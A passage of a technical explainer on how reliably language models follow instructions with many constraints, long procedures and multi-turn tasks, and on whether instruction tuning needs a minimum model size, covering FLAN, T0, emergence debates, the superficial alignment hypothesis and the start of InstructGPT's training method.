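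In separate experiments on three models each, asking for a plan first made no consistent difference, while a round of self-correction or choosing the best of five attempts moved the threshold by at most one or two constraints. If the five attempts had failed independently, they should have raised the all-constraints rate by more than 50 points at the most favourable number of constraints. The actual gain was 22 to 24 points because the models tended to repeat the same failure. A user who keeps asking for another version may therefore get the same mistake again.

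### Why the average rate does not multiply

With eight constraints, the average per-constraint success rate was 40.7%, and the models met all eight 5.7% of the time. Putting the average into the p^k formula gives 0.407^8, which is less than 0.1%. But the formula applies to one model with one success rate, so it can't be used on an average over very unequal models.

If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none, the first follows an eight-constraint instruction completely with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%, and the second never does. Their average success rate on the whole instruction is therefore about 8%, and all the successes come from the first model. Calculating that rate from the average share of constraints they meet, 40%, would underestimate it as 0.4^8, or about 0.07%.

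The 15 real models were similarly unequal. When given eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of them, Claude 4.7 Opus 66.3% and Kimi K2.6 14.7%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, about 20 times the result of averaging the rates first. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of that 1.5%.

That still leaves a gap between 1.5% and 5.7%, which probably comes from variation within each model. A refusal or a response that runs out of tokens fails most of its constraints at once, so the model's other responses must be better than its average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, but it tended to meet every constraint when it did. The low correlation of 0.067 would not reveal this, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which hides a few models with clustered failures. Differences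 in difficulty between constraints may also contribute if easy ones tended to end up in the same prompts. The filter for impossible combinations could have caused this, since it rejected 82% of the candidates with eight constraints.

### Requirements that last through the whole answer

A model can satisfy some constraints at a single point in its response. For example, if it must include the word "solar", writing it once is enough, whatever follows. Other constraints apply to every sentence or every word, so the model can break them at any point until it stops writing.

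A constraint of this kind is a long series of small ones, so the p^k formula applies within it. Suppose a rule requires every sentence to have at least ten words. A model that follows the rule in 98% of sentences has a 0.98^20, or 67%, chance of writing 20 sentences without a mistake. If other demands reduce its reliability to 95% per sentence, that chance falls to 36%, so a small drop in reliability per sentence is enough to make the model usually break the rule.

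Vasileva's results mostly fit this account. Models included a list of required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time on average over all numbers of constraints. They avoided digits 99% and 83% of the time, respectively. The success rate fell from 91% to 44% for starting the sentences in alphabetical order, and from 86% to 30% for starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Each added constraint reduced the success rate, as a share of its original level, about twice as much for constraints on the structure of the text as for those on particular letters and words.

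Vasileva measured how hard each requirement was to maintain by comparing the pass rate with a score that gave partial credit. A 48-word response to a prompt that asked for 50 words scores 0.96 but fails the constraint. A large difference suggests that the model understood the requirement but could not maintain it to the end. Constraints with a larger difference tended to decline faster as the load grew, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.58. However, the difference partly depends on how each scoring program awards credit, since one stray letter hardly lowers the score of a long text.

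Avoiding a given letter is a clear exception. The rule applies to every word, and partial scores were far above the pass rate, but models followed it about as often with many constraints as with one (51% overall and 47% alone). Most violations began in the first fifth of the response. Models seem either to use the forbidden letter almost immediately or to avoid it throughout, so this failure has little to do with losing track of the rule over time.

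### Long procedures and many turns

Procedures test consistency more cleanly, because a researcher can make them longer without making any step harder. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Each model was given two numbers and a written procedure, in which each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided earlier results. The model had to carry out the steps in order and give the final value.

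Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. Many models gave no answer or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. Among models that showed their work, the share of the procedure completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Accuracy dropped by a further 24 points on average when a step could require a result from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent result, so the models also had trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

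Even a very large model can do well on a short procedure and badly on a long one. Six of the 15 models, including Qwen3-4B, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. These drops don't rule out an effect of size, because models that scored near zero on the shortest procedures had few points to lose, and the 15 models came from many different developers.

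Sinha and colleagues separated size from other differences more successfully, and spread the task over a conversation. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The instruction never changed, and the model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

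The models were Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for considerably more turns. This is good evidence that size improves consistency, since the models above 4B hardly differed in how well they performed a single step. Even Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, had at most a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

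Sinha and colleagues tried to reproduce the larger models' advantage by combining several answers from the same model, but this did not produce the same gains. This suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from averaging out random errors.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, whereas the p^k formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, larger models did better, and models of more than 200B parameters were almost perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell at every size. The models apparently continued the pattern of their own mistakes, much as a base model continues a list of writing exercises.

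Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even the 670B-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary at once. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. As with the instructions to give a wrong answer, reasoning before answering could matter more than a larger model.

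Keeping a running total is simpler than most conversations, in which a user adds requirements, changes some and expects others to still apply. The experiment tests only whether a model can keep going, and a model that can't would presumably struggle in a real conversation too.

### Hundreds of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much larger numbers of requirements in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* In their benchmark, IFScale, models must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. The score is a per-constraint rate, the share of those words that appear in the report.

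| Words found in the report (%) | 10 required | 50 required | 100 required | 250 required | 500 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 93.2 | 80.0 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.0 | 72.8 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 16.2 |
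| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |

The best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included just under 69% of the 500 required words. Most errors were omissions, but models sometimes wrote a related word, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With 150 to 200 required words, models were also more likely to miss words near the end of the list.

The three GPT-4.1 models scored in the expected order of size, although OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. The nano model was only 4 points behind the full one with 10 words, but 44 points behind with 100. Because the score counts each word separately, the gap widened because the smaller model's reliability on each word fell faster as the list grew, not because errors compounded. A score that required every word would have widened the gap further. Size is not the only factor, though, since GPT-4o, an earlier flagship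 model, did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 nano with 100 words or more.

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026) reported that newer models included all 500 words. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its test involved relatively few runs, but it first repeated the original experiment on three older models and got similar curves. It then expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it often used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000 when it did not refuse the request.

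GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report, yet it fails more often than not when given seven constraints. The two results come from different tasks and use different measures. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words is still missing 50, so it would score zero on a test that requires every constraint to be met. Required words were also among the constraints that held up best in Vasileva's study. A model can work through a list of words one at a time, but it has to follow a rule about sentence order in every new sentence. Arize's results are therefore strong evidence of progress in keeping track of long lists, but much weaker evidence about instructions in general.

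### How much of this is due to size?

The earliest systematic results on the number of constraints come from 2023, when models were much weaker. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with simple requests and added one constraint at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" became a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The full set had 820 instructions. Programs checked some of the responses, and GPT-4 judged the rest.

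| All-constraints rate (%) | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-Chat-72B | 73.8 | 54.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen-Chat-14B | 62.8 | 47.7 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 55.9 | 38.7 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 59.9 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 58.0 | 47.4 | 35.3 |

The larger Qwen models did better at every level. The 72B model succeeded 1.3 times as often as the 7B model with one constraint and 1.7 times as often with five, although the gap stayed at about 17 percentage points. Among the LLaMA 2 models, a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference.

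These rates are much higher than p^k would predict. GPT-4 met 72.3% of the individual constraints in prompts with five, which predicts that it would meet all five about 20% of the time (0.723^5), but it did so 62% of the time. Many of the added constraints narrow the same request, so a model probably tends to meet or miss them together. The judge may also have passed responses that should have failed. When Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with a program's on responses to five instructions, GPT-4o passed 82% and the program passed 57%, and the gap grew with the number of instructions. But Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments agreed with human experts' on 88% of a sample of 100 responses, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

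Vasileva argues that scale does not predict how well models combine constraints, but the study provides little evidence on this question. Most of the evidence consists of changes in rank between models from different companies, whose sizes are often unknown and whose training differs. The closest to a controlled comparison is between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, which met all constraints in 11.6% and 12.4% of cases. The larger model has nearly six times as many parameters, but its rate was less than one percentage point higher. However, both models are large, and the study included none with only a few billion parameters. Size could therefore have a large effect below 70B and little effect above it.

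Differences in reliability compound across the parts of an instruction, whatever causes them, and training can cause them even between models of the same size. Jiang and colleagues tested three chat models with 13B parameters. Vicuna met a single constraint 71% of the time, WizardLM 69% and LLaMA2-Chat 57%. With five constraints the order reversed, with LLaMA2-Chat at 38%, WizardLM at 36% and Vicuna at 34%. These last gaps are small, but a developer who had tested the models on one constraint would have expected LLaMA2-Chat to come last.

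## Does supervised instruction tuning work only above a certain model size?

Instruction tuning, the simplest kind of tuning, trains a model to reproduce good responses to written instructions. In 2021, researchers at Google found that it made their large models better at unfamiliar tasks but their small models worse. Later results show that it does not make all small models worse. If it did, developers could not have used it to close the gap between small and large models. Nobody has fully explained the original finding.

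### How FLAN learned from instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to perform a task from a description, without worked examples. They tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137B parameters, and called the result FLAN.

For training data, they reused 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an item into an instruction. A translation item could become "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", with "Le chien court." as the response. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a review's sentiment. If a task had a fixed set of possible answers, the instruction listed them.

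The model then trained on a random mixture of these examples, with at most 30,000 from any one dataset. Tuning took less than 2% as many steps as the original training.

A model tuned on translation that does well on a new translation dataset may have learned only to translate. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole clusters of similar datasets. To test natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they tuned a model without any inference datasets or the similar paraphrase datasets. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

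FLAN beat GPT-3 175B on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. For each dataset, these results use the prompt template that scored best on separate development data. Tuning helped much less where the instruction was redundant. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which amount to finishing a sentence.

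Wei and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what made the training work. In one, they held out three clusters of tasks and tuned the model on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with nearly every cluster they added (sentiment analysis contributed little) and had not levelled off at seven.

In another experiment, the FLAN researchers removed the instructions from the training data. One model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another saw the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first was at a disadvantage because its training included no instructions, while the test did. But the second did worse than FLAN even when the test used dataset names like those in its training, so training on instructions probably helped in itself.

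### The smaller models got worse

Wei and colleagues then repeated the tuning at five model sizes: 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' average score on tasks held out of the tuning, but lowered the score of the three smaller models.

The turning point could lie anywhere between 8B and 68B, because the experiment tested no sizes in between. The instructions were short, typically a single sentence, and the held-out tasks covered inference, factual questions and commonsense. The result therefore applies to unfamiliar types of task, and does not show how tuning affected the models' ability to follow instructions with several constraints.

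The comparison may also put the tuned models at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, the untuned model received the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, because it followed instructions poorly. If the size comparison used the same baseline, a small model could have become better at following instructions and still scored lower than its untuned version, which had a prompt that suited it better.

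Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks filled the small models' entire capacity and left them worse at everything else. They thought a larger model would have room for both the tasks and the general skill of following instructions, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, other models with 8B parameters or fewer should also get worse when tuned on about 40 tasks, and adding more tasks should make them worse still.

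### A smaller model that improved

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes nearly the same method, developed at the same time. It presents T0, a model with 11B parameters, and a 3B version.

| | FLAN's smaller models | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 422M, 2B and 8B | 3B and 11B |
| Architecture | Decoder-only: one network reads the prompt and continues it | Encoder-decoder: one part reads the input and another writes the output |
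| Training before tuning | Predicting the next token | Filling in removed pieces of text, then predicting the next token |
| Tuning data | About 40 tasks | 39 datasets |
| Templates per dataset | 10 | About 8, from a pool by 36 contributors |
| Effect on held-out tasks | Worse | Better |

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It did better than the 137B FLAN on two datasets, about the same on two and worse on two.

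This is hard to reconcile with the capacity hypothesis. The 3B version of T0 had less than half as many parameters as the 8B model that tuning had harmed, and it learned from a similar number of datasets. When Sanh and colleagues raised the number of training datasets for the 11B version from 39 to 49 and then to 55, its typical score on held-out datasets rose both times, whereas a model with no spare capacity should have got worse.

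Sanh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the difference. One is that training a model to fill in missing text prepares it better for later tuning than training it to predict the next token, as earlier research had found. The other is that their prompts were more varied, even though each dataset had slightly fewer of them. One prompt for detecting paraphrases is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, whereas the number of templates had made almost no difference to FLAN. But the two projects differed in several ways, and Sanh and colleagues left it to others to separate the effects of those differences.

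They also gave GPT-3 one inference task in ten different wordings. It scored 59% with the wording from OpenAI's paper, but its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the largest base model of the time could be unreliable when an instruction was reworded.

### Tuned models from 80 million parameters up

Later evidence also counts against a general minimum size. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) concludes from studies of models with 77M to 540B parameters that models of all sizes can benefit from instruction tuning.

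Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, tested Flan-T5, a family of models from 80M to 11B parameters that combines T0's type of base model with a larger collection of instructions. The models had to identify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. Scores rose with size up to 3B and were mixed above that. The study didn't include untuned versions for comparison, so it can't show that tuning helped the 80M model, but it does show that most of the benefit of size came well below 68B.

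The same experiment also shows a limit of instruction tuning. Ni and colleagues presented each sentence either as a multiple-choice question, a format all the models had been trained on, or as a relation-classification task, which they had not been trained on. On one dataset, the 11B Flan-T5 had an F1 score of 66.8 with multiple choice and 49.8 with relation classification. The model had the ability to do the task in both cases but used it less well when the instruction was new.

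*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of tuned and untuned small models, testing how well they recognise what a user is asking for. In all six matched pairs below 9B parameters, the instruction-tuned version beat the base version, by 0.012 to 0.095 on a combined score. The tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.632, ahead of the untuned 7B model's 0.600. These modern models are decoder-only, like FLAN, so small models don't need an encoder-decoder design to benefit from instruction tuning. However, their developers did not hold out this kind of task during tuning as strictly as Wei and colleagues did, and modern tuning often includes more than supervised examples.

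There may still be a lower limit. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction tuning of very small models trained on an amount of text closer to the language a child encounters. Tuning helped when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but did not consistently help otherwise. The tests without further training covered grammar and factual knowledge, not conversation, so their results are more like FLAN's than evidence of a failure to follow instructions.

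### How 68B became a threshold

The year after FLAN, Jason Wei led another paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which included FLAN's result in a wider claim about size. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to a certain size and then climbs well above it.

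"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists three-digit addition with a scale of 13B parameters, and "Instruction following (finetuning)" with a scale of 68B and FLAN as the source. The list also covers techniques that bring no benefit below a certain size, and instruction tuning is one of these. The 68B figure is the size of the smallest model that benefited from instruction tuning in Google's experiment. It does not mean that smaller models cannot follow instructions, or that tuning would have failed at 30B.

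Wei and colleagues, whose paper popularised the threshold, were cautious about such figures. They wrote that better data, architectures or training methods might give smaller models an ability, and used instruction following as an example. Their paper already included evidence that the threshold had moved. T0 had shown similar behaviour at 11B parameters, and human raters had preferred the 1.3B version of InstructGPT to much larger models.

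### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

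loss = (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative

probability of the correct token = e^(−loss)

If an answer counts only when every token is right, the chance of a correct answer is the probability of getting one token right, raised to the power of the number of tokens. The same calculation applies to the parts of an instruction. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

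| | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Probability that one token is correct | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Probability that all five tokens are correct | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Average number of wrong tokens out of five | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

An ability that seems to appear somewhere above 10B parameters when we count only perfect answers would show steady progress from the smallest models up if we counted wrong tokens instead.

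Schaeffer and colleagues found that when GPT-3 models multiplied and added numbers, scores jumped with size if the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly if answers got partial credit based on how few tokens needed changing. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

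Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can be misleading too. If a model gives 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that accuracy in the larger test still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% on some problems, though a logarithmic axis made the rise look gradual.

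The scoring argument probably doesn't explain why tuning harmed FLAN's smaller models. All-or-nothing scoring can hide a small improvement or exaggerate a large one, but it wouldn't normally turn an improvement into a decline. If tuning had made the 8B model more likely to produce each correct token, the model should also have produced more correct answers. Scoring might still have made the threshold look sudden, because the effect of tuning could have changed gradually from negative to positive between 8B and 68B.

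### A threshold in loss instead of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 base models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same kind of data but for different lengths of time. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test datasets, whatever their size. A small model trained for long enough could match a larger one trained for less time.

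On eight of the datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

For the exam questions, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option as a continuous score. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. It measures the squared error of the probabilities, and a model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75 without knowing anything:

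(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Below the threshold, the models scored no better than this. The models had apparently become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right, so a smooth curve could give a false impression of progress.

None of these models had instruction tuning, and most of the tests used worked examples, so the results do not show that instruction tuning begins to help at a particular loss. They suggest that 68B parameters was a poor guide to later models because training time matters as well as parameter count.

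### Newer evidence on thresholds

Of the more recent experiments that Berti and colleagues' survey describes in this debate, only one directly measured how well models follow instructions. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed results for 4,569 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks, including IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses meet constraints. They found that scores on all six changed gradually with size, with no sharp transition, and that IFEval scores declined among the largest models.

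This is good evidence against a universal size threshold for obeying constraints, but weaker evidence about any single family of models, because pooling thousands of models with different training could blur a sharp change that occurs at a different size in each family. Tuned models also differed significantly from base models, but the kinds of tuning did not differ significantly from each other.

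Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered a new explanation for sudden jumps in ability. They trained 200 to 250 models at each size on counting and addition tasks, each from a different random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for FLAN's results, because tuning harmed three sizes in a row.

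Other thresholds seem real, but they involve different abilities. Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models began to memorise facts from a small part of their training data only above a certain size, even when measured by loss. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve, however its answers are scored. Following an instruction that requires several steps in a single forward pass might also take a minimum number of layers, but the retrieval task doesn't test that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

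### Does tuning teach the ability or bring it out?

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a model learns to follow instructions during tuning and needs room to store what it learns. The model may instead learn most of the ability from ordinary text, and tuning may make it use that ability.

*LIMA* (2023) named this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities before tuning, and that tuning only teaches it what format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The LIMA dataset therefore contains 1,000 prompts and responses, with varied requests but a consistent style of answer.

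Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned two 7B base models on the LIMA responses alone, without the instructions. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of normally tuned models on new instructions, where a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 2.4% before this training to 43.3% after it, and OLMo-7B's rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

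The models could not have learned from this data to match responses to instructions, so they must already have been able to do so to some extent. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether a base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after normal tuning. However, the base model gave even the right responses a lower probability than other text.

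Training on a single unrelated task also helped. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions after tuning only on poems, and 23.7% after tuning only on maths problems. The exception was a model tuned on chess games, which replied with a list of moves when asked how US states got their names.

Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following without training the model. They multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a simple program with three rules. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, including words such as "I" and "We" that often began the base model's refusals. The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule lowered it to between 10% and 16%.

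Removing the instructions did a lot of harm in FLAN, which seems to contradict these results, but the training data differed. LIMA's responses are full answers in the style of an assistant, whereas many of FLAN's outputs were a label or a translated sentence. A model that has seen only such outputs, or has learned to react to bare inputs, gets little help with a new instruction. FLAN was also tested on giving exact answers to unfamiliar tasks, while Hewitt and colleagues' models were tested on writing responses that a judge liked.

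A win rate of 24% is also far from equal performance, and the opponent was a 7B model tuned on only about 1,000 examples. The judge compared overall quality and did not check whether responses met several constraints at once. The results are also harder to interpret because developers may include instructions in the pretraining text. OLMo's developers had not deliberately done so, which makes its similar results more convincing.

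*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments of this kind show only that simple methods work to some degree, not that everything a model gains from tuning is superficial. Other critics have found that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the amount of tuning that the hypothesis suggests is enough.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what "superficial" means by measuring how much information a model needs in order to perform a task. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

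C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain training examples, changes to the parameters or a prompt, so the measure can compare different ways of adapting a model. Nobody can compute the true minimum size, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. The tasks tested were maths, translation and instruction following. For models of 3B to 32B parameters, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of them.

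Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Strong performance first became possible after the original training, but reaching its full level typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After tuning, far shorter programs achieved the same performance. The original training therefore seems to supply most of what the model needs, and tuning makes it much easier to access. Tuning may still change the model substantially, because program length does not include the information that tuning stores in the parameters.

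If tuning mainly brings out an existing ability, FLAN's small models may have failed because they had too little of it, not because they lacked spare capacity. Later small models could then have benefited from tuning because their original training was longer or better. This explanation would fit Du and colleagues' finding that loss matters more than size. It would also fit the view in *Orca 2* (2023), a paper on training small models to reason, that tuned models remain limited by the knowledge they gained before tuning.

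However, small models need more than a few examples to follow instructions well. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares tuned models with base models given a few example conversations in the prompt. Models of 8B and 9B scored 4.06 on average with examples and 4.45 with tuning. Smaller models from the same families scored 2.83 and 3.74, a gap more than twice as large. Without examples or tuning, the small base models scored only 1.83. Tuning therefore did more for the small models than for the larger ones, the opposite of what happened with FLAN.

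## How did InstructGPT use demonstrations and human preferences?

Supervised instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a second kind of data, in which people ranked responses written by models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to choose between short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had used the same approach to train language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). InstructGPT extended the approach from a single task to a wide range of customer requests.

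GPT-3 first learned to imitate responses that people had written. A reward model, which scores responses, then learned to predict which ones people would rank higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its responses would get higher scores from the reward model.

### Prompts and labelers

Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts that read like instructions, but people rarely sent such prompts to GPT-3, so they asked labelers to write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some matched uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in January 2021. The instructions customers sent to this model became the main source of prompts for the later steps.

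The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal information. They tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

About 57% of the prompts for the reward model asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which public datasets such as FLAN's cover heavily. Roughly a quarter of the prompts contained an explicit constraint, so labelers could consider whether each response met it when they ranked the responses. More than 96% of the data was in English.

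| Step | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The supervised fine-tuning data had about 13,000 prompts but fewer distinct instructions. When a labeler wrote one instruction with several worked examples, Ouyang and colleagues made several prompts from it by changing which examples appeared.

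The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses, but made the final choice subjectively.

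### Learning from demonstrations

One labeler-written prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence containing the word. The labeler's demonstration was a sentence about running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the prompt and learns to make each token of the demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a demonstration y with T tokens:

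supervised loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_(T−1))]

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same calculation as GPT-3's original training, but on text that people wrote to answer requests. Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The model could therefore learn little from them about meeting a requirement throughout a long answer.

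Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch. Developers usually stop training at that point because a rising loss suggests overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples instead of something more general. But the models' responses kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from people, so the researchers continued training and used the reward model's score to choose the final version.

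They did not explain why the two measures diverged, but the loss is a flawed measure of quality because it depends on how well a model predicts a labeler's exact words, and most requests have many good answers. Suppose that there are two equally good ways to begin a reply, and half of labelers use each. A model that gives each opening a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that choice. A model that gives one of them 95% has an average loss of 1.52, although its replies are just as good.

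Ouyang and colleagues used the 16-epoch models mainly as a comparison for the final ones. For reinforcement learning, they trained separate supervised models for only two epochs and mixed in 10% ordinary pretraining text. The 10% mixture gave the best results of the starting points they tested, though the choice made little difference overall.

### Turning rankings into a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and produces a numerical score. It has the same structure as a language model, except that its last layer outputs this score instead of probabilities for the next token.

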